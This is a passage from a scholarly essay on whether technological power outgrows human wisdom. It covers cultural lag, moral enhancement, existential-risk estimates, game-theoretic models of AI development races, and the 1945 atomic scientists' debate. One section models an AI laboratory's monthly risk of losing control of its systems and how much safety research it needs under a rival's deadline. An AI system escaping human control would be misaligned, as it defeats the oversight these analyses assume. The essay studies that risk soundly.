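The philosopher Hans Jonas was more concerned with foresight. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that people now have the power to affect the future further ahead than they can predict it, and that this ignorance is itself an ethical problem. The people most affected may not have been born yet, so they cannot complain. Ord makes a similar point about elections. If humanity's potential lifespan were a single human life, he says, a four-year term would last about four hours, and a visionary who looked three terms ahead would be planning for half a day.

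Ogburn's own example suggests that slowness is only part of the explanation. Germany had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884, so American legislators knew of a solution for thirty years before they generally adopted it. Ogburn mentions procedural obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every two years, but he also says the laws would probably have come sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury. Employers bore the cost of compensation and had little reason to hurry, so more voting power for injured workers would have helped, and more wisdom might have too.

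Slow institutions also have advantages. Von Neumann warned that most first guesses about a technology's social effects are wrong, so a parliament that worked as fast as a laboratory would pass many bad laws. In their encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham object to the metaphor of lagging because it implies that the slower part of a culture must always hurry to catch up. They prefer the writer Alvin Toffler's advice to speed up some changes and slow down others. They also point out that cultural change sometimes comes first, and cite historians who trace the rise of modern technology in Europe to earlier cultural changes. Rules often do come late, but Ogburn's theory does not require this.

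### Feelings suited to small groups

In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) compared people to dogs. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find. Dogs have inherited the appetite without the scarcity, so they overeat if their owners let them. Russell thought that industry had similarly left people with stronger instincts for power and rivalry than they needed, and he worried more about "over-fighting" than about overeating.

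Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu developed this idea in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). For most of human history, they argue, people lived in small groups with simple tools, so they could affect only those nearby, and only for a short time. As a result, people care most about themselves, their families and their friends, and little about the distant future. Their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. They also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and less responsible when many others contribute to the harm.

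These tendencies did limited damage when the most powerful weapon was a spear. They matter a great deal for climate change, where each driver adds a tiny amount to a harm that falls mostly on strangers and people not yet born. Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracies can correct for this, because voters share these tendencies and seldom elect politicians who ask them to consume less.

The evolutionary story explains a tendency, but it does not show how strong the tendency must remain. People can learn calculus, though evolution did not prepare them for it. Ord observes that most people hardly saw environmental damage as a moral question until the 1960s, whereas many now treat recycling as a test of good character. Concern for animals spread in the West somewhat later. Human genes cannot have changed much in that time. Persson and Savulescu could reply that recycling takes little effort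 or money, and that people kept burning more fuel while their attitudes improved. This seems right, and it suggests a more modest version of their claim, that people can learn to care about strangers but act on that concern less readily when it requires more sacrifice.

### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

Tegmark accepts that people have usually acquired wisdom late. They discovered fire and later invented the fire extinguisher, and they built cars long before they fitted airbags. This was tolerable because plenty of people survived each mistake and could learn from it. He argues that people may have only one chance to get things right with nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or very capable AI.

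Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be five-sixths to the power of ten, or about 16 per cent. By contrast, natural hazards such as asteroids must carry a risk of extinction well below 1 per cent per century. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and at 1 per cent the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. That record is little evidence about the risk from new technologies, and the one-in-six figure is Ord's own judgment. He hopes that humanity can grow wise enough to bring the risk down and keep it down, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it can.

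The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, had more faith that people would learn from disaster. He answered the objection that "man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches" by referring readers to the newspapers. He argued that nations had ignored idealists' appeals to give up war for centuries, but formed the League of Nations once scientists had made war destructive enough. Haldane concluded that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them. He thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convince the majority.

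Haldane was right about the next war, and governments founded the United Nations at the end of it. So war can push governments to cooperate, as he argued, but only if people survive it. He allowed that a war might destroy the chance of world government for a couple of thousand years, a delay he said a geologist would find negligible, but extinction would destroy that chance permanently. Von Neumann also doubted that fear lasts. The revulsion that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years, and he saw no guarantee that a real danger would restrain people better than a convincing imaginary one.

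Jonas proposed giving the bad forecast more weight than the good one when humanity's existence is at stake. The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that many past civilisations could have saved themselves with more knowledge, and that a society that slows research may lack what it needs when the next danger arrives. It is unclear how to apply Jonas's rule when stopping research could also be fatal, as it might be for people who need a new vaccine during a plague.

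People can sometimes learn from disasters that nearly happen. Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war. But learning from near misses is difficult, because an official can take one as proof that the safeguards work. The argument from fatal mistakes is therefore strong for technologies that could destroy everyone at once, but weak for those that do their damage gradually. It explains why a delay that people could once survive has become dangerous, but it doesn't establish whether power is growing faster than wisdom.

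### Whether "faster" means anything

If wisdom is as hard to measure as Swartwood thinks, a sceptic may object that it makes no sense to say that power grows faster than wisdom. At best, we might be able to rank people or institutions by how wise they are, but we cannot calculate a growth rate from a ranking.

The objection defeats the literal claim, but a better version of the claim needs no common scale. Life Itself quotes Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as writing that human impotence had "shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". On this view, better tools would put people in more danger even if wisdom stayed the same or improved a little, because the same foolish decision would do more damage.

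Haldane went further, arguing that an increase in power can turn a good action into a bad one. Before anyone understood hygiene, accepting an epidemic with resignation could be a religious virtue. Once people knew how to prevent the disease, doing nothing became an offence. He thought patriotism had likewise changed from good to bad as weapons improved. So the amount of wisdom people need depends on what they can do. The gap is between the judgment and restraint a technology requires and what its users have, and an investigator can look for it one technology at a time.

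This version of the claim may be too easy to confirm, because some technology will always lack good rules. Ogburn noticed that an existing law appears to lag as soon as somebody thinks of a better one, and he warned that not every proposed reform is an improvement.

### Institutions that learn

Deutsch's main objection is that wisdom accumulates too. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he judges political institutions by how well they let people notice bad rulers and policies and remove them without violence. Similarly, scientists may be vain or stubborn, but their rivals have good reason to find their mistakes, so the scientific community can learn even when some of its members refuse to. If institutions can correct mistakes in this way, a society can become wiser even if its people are born no wiser than before.

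The abolition of slavery is the best example of moral learning. Ogburn thought that the culture of ancient Greece, apart from its technology, compared well with that of his own time. But Greek cities depended on slaves, and Aristotle defended slavery as natural. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker discusses abolition at length and credits it partly to argument. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he applauds Wiener's belief that ideas can have as much influence as technology.

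This refutes the claim that wisdom never grows, but it does not show that wisdom grows quickly enough. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but Brazil did not end slavery until 1888, a delay longer than Ogburn's half-century. Moral gains are also easier to reverse than technical ones. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps long after most of the world had outlawed slavery, whereas engineers have seldom forgotten how to build something as useful as a steam engine. Science is an awkward example for the optimists because it produces the new power as well as correcting mistakes. Long-run data can measure moral progress, but not how much of it new technology requires.

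### Tools that improve judgment

Some technologies help people foresee harm. Ord describes how the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues came to the idea of nuclear winter in the early 1980s. They had been building simple climate models of other planets, and realised that soot from burning cities might rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and darken the earth for years. Nobody had experienced such a winter, but modelling helped them recognise the possible catastrophe in advance, as Tegmark asks.

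The argument that power grows faster than wisdom suggests that people should choose which technologies to develop first. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses the proposal to speed up inventions that improve safety and hold back dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this strategy its name in 2002. For example, a laboratory might work on detecting new viruses before it works on altering them.

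Von Neumann would probably have been unimpressed. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that nobody could separate "the lions from the lambs" for more than a few years. The knowledge needed to protect a climate would also help someone use the climate as a weapon. This difficulty is serious, but a lead of a few years can be valuable if people spend it preparing. Russell added that psychologists were already teaching American advertisers how to produce irrational beliefs, and he expected governments to find such skills useful. Better knowledge of how people think can be used to bypass their judgment as well as to improve it.

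Foresight also does not make people willing to act. Sagan's warning gave governments a new reason to get rid of their nuclear weapons, but those governments still have thousands. Tools can improve foresight, which is part of wisdom, but they do much less to improve restraint.

### Changing people instead

Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening restraint directly. They think moral education is too slow for the dangers ahead, and that scientists should look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just. They intend this research to supplement education, and admit that no adequate treatment exists.

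Russell had jokingly suggested something similar in 1924. He imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with a drug that would make them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to take the drug first, because otherwise they would prefer to earn titles by making soldiers more ferocious. His serious point was that only people who were already kind would use such a drug to make others kind. He also expected that ordinary officials would end up running any real programme, and that they might use it to instil obedience in the children of the poor and the habit of command in the children of the powerful.

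The joke doesn't quite prove that moral enhancement is impossible, since people with mixed motives sometimes arrange to behave better than they otherwise would, as when a gambler asks a casino to refuse him entry. But Russell's worry about who would control the treatment is a good one, and there is also a medical difficulty. Oxytocin, a hormone that Persson and Savulescu discuss, has made people more trusting in some experiments, but other work suggests that the effect mainly benefits members of their own group. A drug with that effect could make the problem worse.

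The philosopher John Harris objects that a treatment which removed the ability to do wrong would also remove a valuable freedom, and he would rather improve people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu answer that naturally kind people are no less free than the rest of us, so making others more like them need not reduce their freedom. Their answer works for a treatment that strengthens sympathy and leaves the choice to the person, but not for one that compels good behavior. These objections concern only the proposed remedy, so someone who rejects every form of moral enhancement can still accept that inherited feelings make modern technology harder to handle.

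### Who says that the gap divides people

Most of these writers say that power grows faster than wisdom, but not that this gap divides people. Jonas is concerned with humanity's duty to its descendants, and paragraph 105 of *Laudato Si'* with humanity's lack of training in the use of power. Ord treats humanity almost as one reckless adolescent. He   writes in the opening of *The Precipice* that it lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight", so he does think that people coordinate badly, but he does not say that their technology has driven them apart. Von Neumann wrote about a world already divided into hostile states, and argued that their weapons had outgrown their borders.

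Haldane expected technology to unite people, because faster travel and communication would bring them closer together and the horror of modern war would push them towards a world state. Persson and Savulescu come nearer to the group claim, because they count loyalty to one's own group among the causes of the danger. But they regard this loyalty as a very old feature of human psychology that new weapons have made more harmful.

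Only Russell fully explains how technology deepens a division. Ancient emperors, he says, had to leave distant governors largely to themselves because orders travelled slowly. The telegraph let a central government send instructions at once, and the railway let it send troops to enforce them if necessary. Cheap printing gave a whole country the same news, and state schools taught its children the same lessons. People within each nation became more alike and more obedient to their leaders. But few people organised internationally, so the inventions that united each nation also equipped it to fight the others.

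Russell thought that business could have crossed national borders if its leaders had wanted only money. Two rival oil companies would both earn more by combining, but their owners wanted to win. Football teams likewise do not agree to take turns scoring, although both would score far more goals that way. Russell saw little chance of voluntary agreement, so he placed his hopes in a world government established by force, perhaps under the United States. He then wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable to such a government.

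Russell's account supports the group claim and the harm claim, but it supports the division claim only in part. Nations existed before the telegraph, and Russell says it was not science's fault that they were the main units of organisation. Technology made these existing groups more united internally and more dangerous to one another. That is different from Babel, where one people becomes many, and from a project whose builders quarrel.

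Ogburn and Tegmark describe the opposite effect, in which division contributes to the gap. Ogburn lists the variety of classes and interests in a modern society among the causes of cultural lag, because the people who need a new law often have to get it from people who do not. Tegmark blames what game theorists call a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. In overfishing, one of his examples, each crew has reason to catch as much as it can, even when every crew can see that the fish are running out.

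If Ogburn and Tegmark are right, people fail to control their technology because they are already divided, and better judgment alone will not help much. The fishing crews may all be wise enough to know what they should do, but they still need an agreement and a way to enforce it.

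## Models of lag, rivalry and risk

Formal models can show how much a late rule or a hostile rival matters under certain assumptions, though they cannot measure how fast wisdom grows. Suppose that technological power doubles every T years and that rules arrive L years late. The rules then apply to tools 2^(L/T) times as powerful as the ones they were meant for. If power doubles every ten years and the lag is twenty years, the factor is 4. If power doubles every year and the lag is five years, the factor is 32, so institutions can fall further behind even when they respond four times as fast.

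### Waiting for safety to catch up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) includes an example in which the lag creates a risk of catastrophe, even though nobody disagrees. Protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. The hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time for a world that has survived so far, equals the level of technology at time t divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over the whole future, and the chance of escaping catastrophe forever is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, which is the most severe form of the gap claim.

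A lag would do little harm if people could wait for safety to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how long one AI laboratory might have to wait. The laboratory must keep its monthly risk of losing control of its systems below about 1 per cent. It must also finish within 30 months, 12 more than full-speed development would take, because otherwise a rival could overtake it. Without protection, its final system would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. On Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months if all the laboratory's computers work on it, or about 17 months in total. If safety research is only half as productive, the total rises to 34 months, and no policy can satisfy both limits.

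Doing the safety research before the development leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe in this scenario, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had from the laboratory's services over five years. None of these figures is a measurement, because Gan fits the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 75 per cent is one of those judgments. The model is more instructive about the role of the rival, without which the laboratory could take as long over its safety research as it needed.

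### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which caution slows a team down. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, every team values the resulting disaster at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

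The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. By cutting safety a little, a team improves its chance of beating a rival, which is worth more to it if its enmity is high. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

safety = maximum skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity),

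or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two.

In this model, adding teams raises the risk only if there is enmity between them, because a team that doesn't mind losing to its rivals has no reason to cut corners. A higher maximum skill reduces the risk, because skill then matters more in deciding who wins and a team gains less by being reckless.

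Information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble on safety. If each knows both teams' skill, the risk rises to 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own skill. With an enmity of one half and a maximum skill of 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

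In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and stop at any time, but a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. So although knowing how skilled a rival is can be dangerous, finding out quickly that it has stopped can help.

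Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, disaster is certain, even if both firms are rational and would like to stop together. When trust is high, they almost always stop. When trust is in between, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Of these models, this one best supports the harm claim, because a loss of trust alone can make disaster certain even when both sides want to avoid it.

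Rivalry matters less when both firms are happy to race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can develop their technology faster than a level of safety rises. That level rises at a fixed speed and might represent safety research or the preparedness of institutions. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is above it, and the firms can slow down, pause and start again. If the hazard is high, they can keep to a safe pace without government enforcement, and racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is low, they race, and in between they may do either. Keeping to a safe pace is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

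A hazard can be low by this standard and still be alarming. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. According to the formula in Fudenberg and Koh, both firms would rather race forever than keep pace with safety, as long as the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. At a constant hazard of 4 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within twenty years is 55 per cent. An agreement between the firms would not help, since both already prefer to race. They count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

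Real people do not always calculate as the firms in these models do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but it increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players' taste for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Their early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. These results fit the race models, but the players endangered only themselves, and a real race may also endanger people outside it.

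### Well-meaning people who act alone

Division can be dangerous even among people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can act alone. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

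Suppose that several laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. With ten laboratories, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories, that chance rises to 92 per cent.

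Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. If the ten laboratories decided by majority vote, six of them would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about three in a million. But this figure holds only if they judge independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to err together, as banks and regulators did in 2008. In that case, ten laboratories acting separately are little more dangerous than one, and a vote among them provides little protection.

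Conformity can also block actions that would do good. If any of the ten could veto a useful publication, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it about 40 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. The curse is therefore a good reason for caution when a mistake would be very harmful and impossible to undo, but a much weaker reason to let a committee decide everything.

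### Richer societies may buy more safety

The models of racing support slowing down, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down can also be dangerous. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, catastrophe will eventually come at any speed of progress unless the hazard falls towards zero. If it does fall, faster progress means that people spend fewer years at the dangerous levels. A world that stopped at today's technology would have to live with nuclear weapons indefinitely, and they would eventually cause a catastrophe.

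The hazard might fall because safety is something of a luxury. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more income for safety. They might ban a profitable but risky process, for example, or pay for a system that detects new diseases. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution. The result depends on several assumptions:

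- The danger comes from having a technology, not from discovering it.
- Better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but a society that spent all its extra income on safety could bring the hazard down.
- Extra income loses its value to people quickly enough. If it loses value too slowly, catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy.
- A single planner makes the best choices for the whole society, although the planner may care little about the distant future.

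In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology improves by 2 per cent a year and existential risk is now about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead at once would raise that chance by only 0.7 of a percentage point, but permanent stagnation would be fatal. The 2025 version of their *Existential Risk and Growth* states that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

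If the danger comes from discovering new technologies, faster progress can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it the same, and stopping altogether would be safest. Gan includes both kinds of danger. A laboratory that slows down is exposed for longer to the danger from the systems it already runs, but each new step remains just as dangerous.

The assumption of a single planner is the most doubtful one for a divided world. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whoever pays, so each would prefer to leave the cost to others. A rough calculation with the simulation's numbers assumes twenty equal countries, each of which pays the full cost of its own restraint but gets only a twentieth of the benefit. Each country therefore acts as if survival were worth a twentieth as much, and the hazard does not begin to fall until technology is almost nine times as advanced as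 at the turning point in the united world. At 2 per cent growth, that takes more than another century. The countries eventually become rich enough to want safety, but they live with very dangerous technology for generations before then, and the chance of long-run survival drops from about 65 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

### Whether the danger will pass

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows how much depends on the hope that risk will fall. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The sum of these chances, (1 − r)/r, is the expected number of further centuries. That number is 4 for a risk of 20 per cent, 5 for Ord's one in six, and 999 for 0.1 per cent. People who think the risk is high and constant should therefore expect a short future,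 and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century to the expected number.

Surviving the present would be worth far more if humanity were passing through what Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk would be low. But this holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later period very safe. Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 per cent, Thorstad values this reduction at 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before the safe period began.

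Sagan and Ord hope that wisdom will catch up. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how that growth would reduce the risk by enough. Cutting the risk per century from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make each century two hundred times safer. He adds that future technology will probably be more powerful than today's, so the usual reason for thinking that risk is high now is also a reason to expect higher risk later.

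Thorstad tests the hope on patience and unity, two of the virtues that Ord wants humanity to acquire. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. As for unity, China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting humanity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5 per cent, the factor would be only twenty. Thorstad considers this far too little. The calculation with twenty countries suggests that it could be enough, because a factor of twenty in how much governments value survival determines whether they begin to buy safety in time, but the calculation assumes that money can buy safety.

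He doubts that it always can. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without new technology, and the technology to deflect asteroids could also direct one at the earth. He also criticised an early draft of the growth model for treating consumption as the source of risk, when the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology raise the hazard directly, and believe his criticism no longer applies. The new version still depends on a planner who acts for everyone.

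Risk might also fall without anyone becoming wiser. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that some dangers come only once. Machines far more intelligent than people may turn out to be impossible, or humanity may survive their arrival, and either way that danger does not return every century. This is a fair objection to treating risk as constant, though other dangers could replace those that pass.

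The claim that wisdom will catch up is therefore a hope until somebody identifies a mechanism. The growth model provides one that requires little moral wisdom, since people need only become richer and want to stay alive. But it requires a great deal of institutional wisdom, because someone has to turn people's wish to stay alive into a policy for the whole world, and according to the gap claim, that ability is lacking.

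### When division protects

Division protects people only from harmful projects that no group can carry out alone. Suppose that each of ten groups has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. If all ten must take part, the chance that the project goes ahead is 0.05 to the power of ten, or about one in ten trillion. If any one group can carry it out alone, the chance is about 40 per cent.

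| Situation | Effect of division on the risk |
|---|---|
| The harmful act needs everyone's help | Lowers it |
| Any one group can do the harm alone, and the groups judge independently | Raises it, even if all mean well |
| All the groups make the same mistakes | Makes little difference |
| Teams race and cannot bear to lose to one another | Usually raises it |
| Teams race but do not mind who wins | Makes no difference if none knows its own skill |
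| Both rivals would stop if they trusted each other | Raises it, possibly to certainty |
| Both rivals prefer to race | Makes little difference, since an agreement would not slow them |
| Safety costs money and benefits every country | Raises it, because each country pays too little |

A technology can move down this table as it becomes cheaper, for example when a small firm can build a weapon that once took a large national programme.

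These models support the harm claim under fairly clear conditions, but they give almost no support to the division claim. The models assume the number of teams, their enmity and their distrust from the start, and in none of them does a gap between power and wisdom turn a united people into rivals.

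## Historical cases offered for the thesis

Writers looking for historical examples of a technology turning partners into rivals usually start with the atomic bomb. History News Network's *AI the Latest Instance of our Capacity for Innovation Outstripping our Capacity* (2023) offers five cases: nuclear weapons, climate change, social media, spyware and AI. It also quotes General Omar Bradley's remark that ours is "a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants".

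A case supports the whole thesis only if the technology developed faster than the rules governing it, the people who built or used it became divided, and the lack of rules caused the division. The atomic scientists deserve the most attention because they built the technology together and then fell out.

### Chicago against the Scientific Panel, 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished its main tasks (Carnegie Endowment, 2016), and some of its scientists had begun to think about what the bomb would mean after the war.

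Seven of them, led by the refugee German physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret memorandum on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. The country could not monopolize the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had some. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because it might tempt an enemy who feared being outgunned to strike first. Only an international agreement with real inspection could offer protection, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for one. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

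Five days later, four of the project's senior scientists gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The other two members of this Scientific Panel were Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. The panel too hoped to improve international relations, and it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the government's advisory committee on the bomb accepted the panel's view on 21 June.

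The panel itself may have been divided. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, cites a letter in which a friend of Ernest Lawrence wrote that Lawrence had spent about an hour arguing for a demonstration. Lawrence replied that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. By then Japan had announced its surrender, so he had some reason to play the argument down.

In July Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender. An earlier version had opposed any atomic attack in that war, but only 59 people in Chicago signed it, so Szilard rewrote it to attract more signatures. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

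The same month Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory, polled its scientists at Arthur Compton's suggestion. About two-thirds of the academic staff he approached voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
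| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also the vaguest, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a town. Of the 150 voters, 108 wanted some kind of demonstration followed by a chance to surrender, and only 19 ruled out military use. Even in the laboratory that produced the Franck Report, most scientists took a position between the report's and the panel's.

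In the summer of 1945 these people disagreed, but they could still understand one another. Compton and colleagues summarised the case for a demonstration fairly before rejecting it. Both sides hoped to prevent another war but differed over what would persuade governments to cooperate. Franck thought that an attack on a city would make America's promises worthless. Compton, in his covering letter to the Secretary of War, feared that without a military demonstration the world would not accept the sacrifices that lasting security required.

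The lack of rules did contribute to the dispute. Franck and colleagues pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that polls showed Americans would oppose using gas even if it shortened the war. But people outside the project had never heard of the atomic bomb and could not form an opinion about it, so a few scientists had to debate its use in secret memoranda.

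### The plans for international control

The atomic bomb's builders and their governments foresaw the danger early. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces proposals for international control to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944, a year before the first test. In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out a detailed scheme, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan after the officials who oversaw it. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would be helpless if the system collapsed.

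Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the United Nations. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates that they faced "a problem more of ethics than of physics", which is close to the gap claim. He kept the authority but added automatic punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with his own plan.

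| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | An international authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, but private firms keep more of the mining | Each state keeps its own facilities and promises not to make weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in stages, with their final fate left vague | Disposed of once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |
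| Cheating | Mostly a matter of early warning | Swift punishment without a veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) adds that the commission was dissolved in 1952 and that a much weaker agency followed in 1957.

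Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Inspection was a deeper problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned enough about the Soviet Union to make Stalin feel exposed to attack.

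American officials were also badly informed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, so many officials saw little urgency. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Secrecy confused even the government's own planners, and a war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven. These errors are good evidence of a gap between technological power and institutional wisdom, especially since Franck and colleagues had expected rivals to need only three or four years to overcome the American head start.

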